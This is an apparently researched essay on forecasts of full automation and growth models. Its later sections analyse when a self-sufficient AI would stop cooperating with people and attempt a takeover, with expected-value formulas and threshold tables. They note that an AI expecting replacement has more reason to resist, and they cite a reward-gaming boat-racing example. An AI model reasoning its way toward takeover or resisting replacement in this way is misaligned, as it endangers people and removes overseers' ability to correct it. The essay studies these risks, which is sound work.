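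It would be odd if most of the remaining human tasks held back the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti include professional sport among the tasks that people may always do, and their model treats every task as essential. Taken literally, the model implies that an economy without footballers could not produce steel. Restrepo avoids this problem by separating *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work or its price also grows without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows.

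In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, and output grows as fast as computing power. People may keep some supplementary work because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason. The survival of many human jobs would then be weak evidence of how fast the economy could grow.

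Cost disease would still affect these services. As manufactured goods became cheaper, families might spend most of their income on childcare and live music, and GDP could grow slowly even while steel production doubled annually. Predictions of slow GDP growth and of an industrial explosion could therefore both be right.

Remaining human jobs would slow industry if other production had to wait for them, whatever the reason people still do them. A law requiring a human engineer to approve every new factory, for example, would limit construction just as a fixed number of permits would. Human judges who settle land disputes could have a similar effect.

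This also affects how much output an economy loses by protecting human jobs. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. In their 20-year scenario, the government begins to hold automation back after about year 14. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually loses almost all of its potential output. The loss is so large because every protected task in the model is an input to everything else. Reserving childcare and live music for people would reduce industrial output much less, although it would support wages only as long as customers were willing to pay for them.

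Preferences for human workers may not last either. Restrepo doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is convincing where people care mainly about the result, as in medicine, but less so where they care that a human is performing, as in sport. If some customers would refuse a machine at any price, his limit on wages wouldn't apply to the people who served them.

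### What decides between slow and explosive growth

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that growth estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. The task models suggest that forecasters who agreed about AGI would still have much to disagree about. If machines can eventually do every essential task, and the economy can keep building machines, the models allow growth far above today's. If people must always do even one essential task, growth eventually depends on how fast they improve at it.

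For forecasts of the next few decades, the pace of automation matters more than this final state, but nobody measures that pace well. Researchers could replace ChatGPT's estimates with yearly surveys of what machines do without help in a fixed list of workplaces. If the remaining human tasks shrank by 5% a year, growth would be about 7% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 10% at 0.5. Uncertainty about the elasticity would therefore matter less than whether the pace was 2% or 20% a year.

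The share of national income spent on AI is another useful sign. Cheaper AI lowers the share if AI keeps doing the same tasks, while new tasks raise it. In early 2026, the revenue growth of leading AI companies was still speeding up even though the price of a given level of ability was falling, so the spread to new tasks and users currently outweighs the fall in prices. If the share levelled off while AI kept getting cheaper, as happened with computers after 2000, bottlenecks would be the likely explanation.

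Restrepo's definition also gives a way to find bottlenecks. If electricians' pay rose much faster than other wages while robots and computing became cheaper, electrical work would probably be holding production back. If retrained office workers then filled the vacancies within months, the ceiling would be closer to the higher figures for workers who can switch jobs. But pay reacts slowly, and unions or licensing rules can also raise it. Factory records of how long machines stand idle for lack of a worker would reveal a bottleneck sooner.

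## Comparing the published forecasts

Published forecasts for full automation and related milestones range from 2027 to the next century. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but forecasters who use the same definition also disagree by decades.

The table covers individual forecasters and two large groups. The first is the 2,778 AI researchers whom Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The second is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose latest dates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics.

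| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Median | Other stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | By early 2036 | "Might" exist by early 2031 |
| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | About 2076 | Under 10% by 2046, 10–20% never |
| Cotra | April 2026 | AI research adequacy | About 2028 | None |
| Cotra | April 2026 | AI research parity | About 2030 | None |
| Cotra | April 2026 | AI research supremacy | About 2031 | None |
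| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 | 30% by 2035 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Fully automated AI research | 2027 | Over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work (TED-AI) | None given | 35–65% before 2028 |
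| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |

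Cotra's dates for AI research come from intervals in the April post in Planned Obsolescence. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Her dates for self-sufficient AI come from the January post. Both posts predate METR's November report on the faster pace at Anthropic.

Cotra and Lee are the only two forecasters in the table who give separate dates for the same milestone, and their medians are 40 years apart. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about robots, since they disagree much less about software. In their joint interview, Cotra recalls Lee writing that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within ten years but lack the bodies. Lee also thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people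 affordably.

Medians can also make two forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's median dates differ by 13 years, but Erdil puts the odds of superhuman AI before 2029 at about 20% and Kokotajlo puts them at just over 50%. Patel, who hosted their debate, reports that they didn't consider this a huge difference and agreed that the world needs a plan in either case. A government that prepares for a 50% risk should probably prepare for a 20% risk too.

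The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes governments delaying superintelligence until 2040, which the project recommends but doesn't predict. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the two milestones should fall close together because occupations are made up of tasks.

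*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly says that the occupations question requires deployment, when its wording explicitly excludes adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they note two other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

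It seems more likely that the gap comes from researchers thinking about the hardest job to automate. Disruption could explain a gap of 69 years only if they considered a long interruption of science very likely. Someone who pictures a particular occupation that is hard to automate may notice obstacles they wouldn't think of when asked about "every task".

The way Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the tasks question, forecasts from respondents who named years reached 50% after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

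To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047, which need not be the middle respondent's date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and averaging the curves require judgement. The 50% date for occupations was 93 years away, so it depended partly on extending curves decades beyond the answers of respondents whose questions went no further than 50 years ahead.

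The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart, while the median dates, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart, so the survey is more informative about early possibilities than about the median. A forecaster should treat the gap between the medians as a measure of how unstable the answers are, rather than choose whichever date seems more reasonable.

These answers are also old. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, and just one year later the dates were 13 and 48 years earlier. When AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace answered that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". In April 2026, the review of AGI forecasting still used the 2023 round as the latest large survey.

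### Newer panels of experts

LEAP is more recent but covers only office work. To meet its definition, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI must also be on sale, and most panellists must agree that it exists.

The LEAP experts give an 80% chance that the milestone is reached before 2100, and their median of 2050 applies only to those cases. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%. It rises to 50% by the year in which the milestone has been reached in 62.5% of those cases. The experts' 50% and 75% points are 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median at about 2057. This later date is the better one to compare with Cotra's and Lee's, which already allow for the possibility that the milestone never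 comes.

Questions about what a panel will believe are easy to misread. On an earlier question about rapid AI progress by 2030, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose rapid progress as the best description of events, according to a correction in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. This is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, since someone could predict that split while being quite sure that progress would be moderate.

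The most detailed economic forecasts are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Its survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave the odds that a panel of experts would choose each of three descriptions of AI in 2030.

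In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory. The scenarios require AI to match people on cost and reliability, whether or not firms have adopted it.

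| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario, which is a little weaker than full automation, about a one-in-seven chance by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for US economic growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without assuming any scenario. AI professionals expected 5.3% in the rapid scenario. At 3.5%, the economy takes 20 years to double, whereas Binder calculates that fully automated industry could double every one to three years.

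The economists were forecasting GDP, not physical output, and they cited slow adoption and infrastructure bottlenecks. But their forecast also depends on the strong assumption that firms would leave such capable machines largely unused for two decades. They were unsure of the forecast themselves, and their 10th to 90th percentile range for growth in that scenario was 1% to 7%.

Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, with AI causing about half of the decline. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their range as 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different beliefs about when such AI would arrive.

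### Why dates moved later in 2025 and sooner in 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts show the changes most clearly because he and his colleagues revise them often. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone. In the scenario, AI could survive without people as early as 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028. The most likely year usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

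During 2025, progress seemed slower than in the scenario. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described this as a move from 2027 to the early 2030s. That overstated the change in Kokotajlo's own view, since 2027 had not been his median and his new date for automated coding was late 2029.

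By April 2026, forecast dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding up to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited new models, an updated set of METR tasks and a faster doubling of the time horizon. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of his revision.

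FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasters who had published at least two dates for the automation of most mental work, though it had to stretch that definition for some of them. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier, but between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

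*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published over the summer, mainly added new methods and changed the forecast dates little. Then METR published its report on Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

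The surprise is a good reason to expect automated research sooner, but also to distrust the model that failed to predict it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores are rising 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it judges the difficulty of the tests, and at the lower end there would be little acceleration to explain.

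Erdil has also moved his forecast earlier. His new date for full automation is about five years before his old date for automating remote work, although full automation is harder.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1957 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, and machines still can't do all human work six decades after Simon's 1965 prediction. Simon knew the technology as well as anyone, so expertise in AI doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts.

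Researchers have also been slow to recognise how long AI would take to master particular tasks. Grace and colleagues had asked about 18 of their tasks in 2016, and by the later surveys the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later.

The more recent *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of benchmark progress in 2025 but apparently underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. But by November they judged AI's speed-up of research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

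The LEAP experts were too cautious about software. They predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours for the same success rate.

None of these results tests a forecast of full automation. Predictions about benchmarks can be checked within months, but it is too early to check predictions about robots running a mine. A good record on software is therefore weak evidence of accuracy about the physical steps, where Lee and Cotra disagree most. Lee is cautious partly because he misjudged how quickly delivery robots would spread.

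### Who makes the forecasts

People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to spend their careers forecasting it, while those who think it is a century away mostly work on something else and publish no date. A list of well-known forecasters therefore probably leans towards early dates, even if each forecaster is honest and careful.

Large surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. Of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted, 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and location but couldn't adjust for interest in AI. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and few people without a strong interest would finish it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that people who had studied in Asia expected machines to master all tasks much sooner than those who had studied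 in North America.

Specialists and generalists also give different odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to soon compress six years of advances into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Specialists may know more about the technology, and superforecasters have a better record on other subjects, but it is unclear which advantage matters more for an unprecedented event.

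Agreement among forecasters can be weaker evidence than it seems. Several revised their forecasts because of METR's report, so an error in it would affect them all. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research soon. If those researchers then read *AI 2027*, which partly reflects their own views, they could mistake it for independent confirmation.

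Some forecasters benefit from predicting early dates, which make their messages more urgent. AI companies can attract investors by promising rapid progress, and The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that some of the boldest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". The AI Futures Project published its November forecast together with a call for AI companies to pause.

A forecaster's employer is a poor guide to their views. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and gives later dates than Kokotajlo, who wants to slow such companies down. It is more useful to check whether forecasters state odds that events could prove wrong and explain what changed their minds. Financial rewards for accuracy rarely help, because full automation is too far off. Even Karger and colleagues awarded prizes for the best reasoning instead.

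### Combining the steps into one date

A forecaster who distrusts the published dates can estimate how long each step will take and add the estimates. For illustration, suppose there are three steps: the wait until AI can do all remote work, the extra time until robots can do all physical work, and the extra time until industry has built enough machines. Each step is more likely to overrun by decades than to finish decades early, so its distribution is skewed toward longer times.

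| Step | Five equally likely values, in years | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | 2, 3, 5, 10, 25 | 5 | 9 |
| Capable robots | 1, 2, 4, 8, 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Build-out | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 3 | 4 |

Adding the medians gives 12 years, or late 2038, which is too early. If the steps are independent, only 40 of the 125 equally likely combinations (5 × 5 × 5) take 12 years or less, so the chance of finishing by then is 32%. The median for the three steps together is 16 years, or late 2042. It is later because a fast step can save only a few years, while a slow one can add twenty, and with three steps there is a good chance that at least one will be slow. Averages, unlike medians, can be added, and in this example they total 20 years.

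Realistic distributions have too many combinations to count, so forecasters have a computer draw a value for each step, add the values, and repeat this thousands of times. The median is the middle result.

The steps may be linked. If AI masters remote work early, it can help engineers design robots, while a financial crash could delay all the steps. In the fully linked case below, all three values come from the same position in their lists, so a 25-year wait for remote work always comes with a 20-year wait for robots. In the partly linked case, the values share a position half the time and are independent otherwise.

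| Relation between the steps | Chance of 5 years or less | Median, in years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 16 | 5% |
| Partly linked | 12% | 14 | 12% |
| Fully linked | 20% | 12 | 20% |

Adding the medians of the steps gives the correct overall median only when the steps are fully correlated. Correlation also makes very fast and very slow transitions much more likely, which matters more for safety planning than the four-year change in the median. A forecaster who treats the steps as independent would give a very fast transition a 3% chance when it could be 20%.

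A longer wait for AI to master remote work could instead mean a shorter wait for capable robots afterwards. If remote work takes 25 years, robot makers will have had that time to improve robots' hands and motors, so the remaining wait may be short, which would narrow the range.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up AI research. If people would need four years and AI makes progress five times as fast, the step takes about ten months. An error in the speed-up would shift several steps in the same direction, so a forecaster should sample that error once for the whole chain rather than separately for each step.

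In the example, even if the steps are fully linked, the chance of finishing within ten years is only 40%, whereas Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by then. She expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, so the extra waits after remote work could be much shorter than in the table. Lee's median is 50 years. If AI had the necessary mental abilities in ten years, and mass-producing capable robots took the 10 to 20 years he allows, that would leave another 20 to 30 years for developing the first such robot, or somewhat less because medians don't add exactly.

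## Judging whether an AI that needs no human labour would still cooperate with people

An AI that needs human labour has a practical reason to cooperate with people, and would lose that reason once it could keep itself running without them.

1. An AI has goals of its own, which it can pursue only while it keeps running.
2. It keeps running only because people generate its power, make its chips and repair its machines.
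3. Destroying these people, or turning them against it, would therefore harm its goals.
4. A self-sufficient AI could do all of this work without people.
5. It could therefore destroy or alienate people without harming its goals in this way.
6. Self-sufficiency therefore removes one of its reasons to cooperate.

An AI that needs no human labour would lack one reason to cooperate with people, but it might have others. To conclude that it would turn against people, one would also have to show that it had no other reason to cooperate. Most people don't need their neighbours' labour but still leave them in peace, because they like them, trade with them or fear the police.

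The argument also assumes that the AI has goals of its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect companies to build AIs that pursue goals because such AIs can do more valuable work. A goal here is a result that the AI's actions tend to bring about, whether or not the AI is conscious. Developers shape goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, so an AI may learn a different goal from the one they intended. One AI being trained to race boats in a video game instead circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points. Another learned to collect shields in a world full of monsters and kept collecting them in a world with no monsters.

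These examples show that training can produce unintended goals, but not how often it will do so in more capable systems. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with very alien motives could follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, people could rely on an AI that didn't share their values, and its self-sufficiency would be much less dangerous.

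### When losing human labour changes the choice

Suppose an AI does have goals that conflict with people's, and compares cooperation with an attempt to take over. It cooperates as long as

*C* ≥ *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *L*

where *C* is the value of cooperating, *p* the chance that a takeover succeeds, *V* the gain from success, *D* the cost of failure, and *L* the loss of human labour. To avoid counting the lost labour twice, *V* assumes that all the work goes on as before.

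In the table, *V* is 100 and *D* is 50. Human labour is worth 30 to the AI before self-sufficiency and nothing afterwards.

| Value of cooperating | Chance of success | Value of attempting takeover before | Value after | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | −5 | 25 | Cooperates before and after |
| 40 | 70% | 25 | 55 | Cooperates before, attempts takeover after |
| 60 | 70% | 25 | 55 | Cooperates before and after |
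| 40 | 95% | 62.5 | 92.5 | Attempts takeover before and after |

Self-sufficiency changes the AI's choice only in the second row. Rearranging the formula gives the highest chance of success at which the AI still cooperates:

*p* = (*C* + *D* + *L*) / (*V* + *D*)

If cooperating is worth 40, the chance of success above which an AI would not cooperate falls from 80% to 60% when it stops needing human labour. The change makes no difference to an AI with a 50% chance, which would cooperate either way, or to one with a 95% chance, which would not cooperate in either case.

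The loss of labour matters more to an AI that has little else to lose. Suppose the AI expects its owner to replace it soon, so cooperation and failure both matter little to it. If *C* and *D* are both 5, the threshold falls from 38% to under 10%. This case is realistic because companies routinely retire old software and can legally do the same with AIs.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real AI, so the formula is more useful for checking arguments than for predicting behaviour. It does show that the effect would be gradual, since each fall in the AI's need for people lowers the threshold a little and self-sufficiency is only the point where *L* reaches zero.

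The other terms would probably change at the same time. Robots that can repair power stations might also make a takeover easier, and an AI that buys less from people gains less from trading with them. Suppose the AI starts in the first row of the table, where cooperation is better by 45. After it becomes self-sufficient, its chance of success is 80%, failure is worth −30 and cooperation is worth 30. An attempted takeover is then worth 74, which is 44 more than cooperation. No longer needing human labour accounts for only 30 points of this 89-point change, or about a third. Someone who thinks dependence restrains AI only slightly could therefore still worry about the machines that would end that dependence.

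An AI might also be unsure whether it was self-sufficient, because there would be no safe way to test this. If it were 90% sure, and would lose the whole gain of 100 if it were wrong, its expected loss from doing without human labour would still be 10. People would also be a useful backup, because they could restart a power grid if a solar storm disabled the robots. But an AI that valued people only as a backup would need few of them, and it could eventually build a second set of machines instead.

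### Trade and comparative advantage

The usual economic reason to expect cooperation is comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

An AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to free its computing power for more valuable work. Suppose an hour of server maintenance takes computing power that the AI could otherwise use for research worth $50. A person needs three hours to do the same job but uses none of the AI's chips, so the AI gains if it can hire that person for less than $50 in total. Greater ability wouldn't necessarily end this trade, because if the AI's research became worth $500 an hour, it would have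 even more reason to leave the maintenance to someone else.

This works only if the AI is short of something that people can live without, such as AI chips. People do need energy. If energy limits the AI, and supporting a human worker takes more of it than running a robot, the AI would do better to use the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a more capable AI might solve its energy problem, for example by developing fusion, and then be short of chips again.

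That might preserve the trade for a while, but not if growth continues indefinitely. Factories can make more chips, but the land and energy within reach are limited, so a growing AI population would tend to run short of the resources that people need to live.

### Why wages could fall below subsistence

Comparative advantage can keep people in work at wages too low to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how wages could fall this far with a standard model of output:

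*Y* = *A* × *N*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *T*^*c*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *N* the number of workers, *K* the stock of machines and buildings, and *T* the amount of land or another resource in fixed supply. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. AIs that can do any job count as workers, so building more of them affects wages in the same way as adding human workers.

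If the number of workers grows but nothing else does, each worker has fewer machines to work with. When *a* is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in workers cuts the wage by 84%. This could happen soon after AIs learn to do every job, because companies can produce computer hardware much faster than railways or factories.

If the number of machines grows as fast as the number of workers, the shortage of land still lowers the wage, as in Korinek and Suh's model. When both are multiplied by *n*, the wage falls to *n*^(−*c*) of its former level. At *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold increase halves the wage, and a millionfold increase cuts it by three quarters. Better technology can offset this, and if *A* doubled during the thousandfold expansion, the wage would stay the same.

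Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AI can do every job, but expects them to fall eventually because technology can't improve for ever. Even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

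The reasoning is stronger for the long run than for the 20-year forecast, which depends on whether AIs multiply faster than technology improves.

A wage below subsistence suggests that an AI may have little incentive to cooperate with people, even if they have other income. At that wage, an hour of human work is worth less to an employer than the resources that keep the worker alive. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, dealing with that person costs $2, and the AI could use the person's land and energy to earn $5. The AI gains $3 a day by keeping the worker. If growth raises the value of the land and energy to $20, the AI would gain $12 a day by taking them and doing without the work.

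Dealing with people could also become more burdensome. They need instructions and sleep, they make mistakes, and they might sabotage the equipment. An AI that worked thousands of times faster than people would have to plan around their slowness.

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger party does better by trading than by taking what the other owns. People who lived on dividends would depend entirely on AIs continuing to respect their property.

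### Fear of failure and of other AIs

An AI that gained nothing from trade might still avoid a fight because fighting is risky and destructive. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, people and AIs each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

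The same calculation is much less comforting if the AIs are far stronger. If they had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2% of resources, they could expect to get 93.1% of the original resources by fighting, and people could expect 4.9%. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 6.9%. That might be plenty in a very rich economy, but the AIs could demand a new deal whenever they became stronger.

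Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to ignore its losses from war altogether. It would need weapons that took few resources to make, killed people without damaging anything useful, and acted before anyone could retaliate. People could make this harder by preparing to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. Doing so might hurt the AI badly while leaving most ordinary computing intact.

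A retaliation system would deter a self-sufficient AI as long as the AI still needed new chips from factories that people could destroy. But the AI might have built its own factories, perhaps in places people couldn't reach. The system could also go off by accident. It would be most reliable in the years before self-sufficiency, when the AI's dependence on people already gives it a reason for restraint.

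An AI might fear other AIs for longer than it fears people. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs would want a legal order to protect them from one another as well as from people. An AI that broke its agreements with people might lose the trust of its other trading partners, and a weaker AI might side with people against a stronger one.

A balance of power among AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs had a reason to defend them. Two countries can stay at peace with each other while both take land from a third. The AIs might also not be rivals. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating millions of copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate.

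### Contract and property rights for AIs

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, so a company can shut it down or retrain it as soon as a better one is available. Salib and Goldstein think this puts people and AIs in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

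They doubt that a simple right not to be shut down would help. Such a right would benefit AIs only at people's expense, so AIs would have reason to expect people to repeal it. A contract not to attack would be no better, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Instead, they propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then, for example, earn computing power for its own projects by inventing a vaccine.

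In their model, each such exchange gives each side 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned just over 5,000, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting* (counting later gains for less than immediate ones) and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only when the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, all future exchanges together are worth at most 3,000. The discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange, which is easy with thousands of exchanges a year.

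A more serious problem is that the winner of a war in this model takes 5,000 and earns nothing more, but a self-sufficient AI could keep producing with the land, energy and factories it had seized. If it could make everything it used to buy from people, it would lose nothing when trade ended. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights would not protect people once human labour had no value to AIs.

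Even when trade is valuable, peace depends on trust, because each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI would then attack if it thought people were more than 50% likely to attack. If trade were worth 10,000, that threshold would rise to 83%. Legal rights could help by giving AIs a reason to believe that people intend to keep the peace.

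Some evidence comes from human conflicts. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could easily replace the other. Salib and Goldstein also mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, even though this damaged Portugal's trade. The merchants' economic value didn't protect them from a much stronger institution that wanted what they owned.

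### Whether rights would make AIs more dangerous

Rights could also help AIs become self-sufficient sooner, since an AI that can own property could buy robots, mines and power stations. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use their computing power. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely.

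One of their suggestions is a law forbidding AIs from getting better at valuable tasks that people still do more efficiently. This would preserve some of the AIs' dependence on people that automation would otherwise remove. But it would also make people poorer than they could be, and any country that ignored the rule would gain an advantage.

Salib and Goldstein think rights would matter mainly for AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which still have something to lose. Rights would therefore have to be in place before an AI became self-sufficient, while it still had reasons to value them. Rights would be most dangerous if they helped a moderately powerful AI become so strong that it no longer feared war or needed trade.

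*Against Coercion* proposes a stronger form of property. An AI would own its *weights* (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. This would give the AI more to gain from peace, but it would also remove people's simplest way of stopping it.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the fear that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. It proposes resolving such conflicts as human rights law does, by weighing one right against another. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without harming it permanently, so safety measures may not conflict with its rights. This argument is good for short pauses but weaker when an owner wants to replace an AI permanently, which is when the AI has most reason to resist.

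### When everyone respects property and people still lose

Owning property might not protect people even if no AI ever broke the law. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity. Machines produce consumer goods and more machines, and their software decides how much of each to make. New machines inherit the software of the machines that built them.

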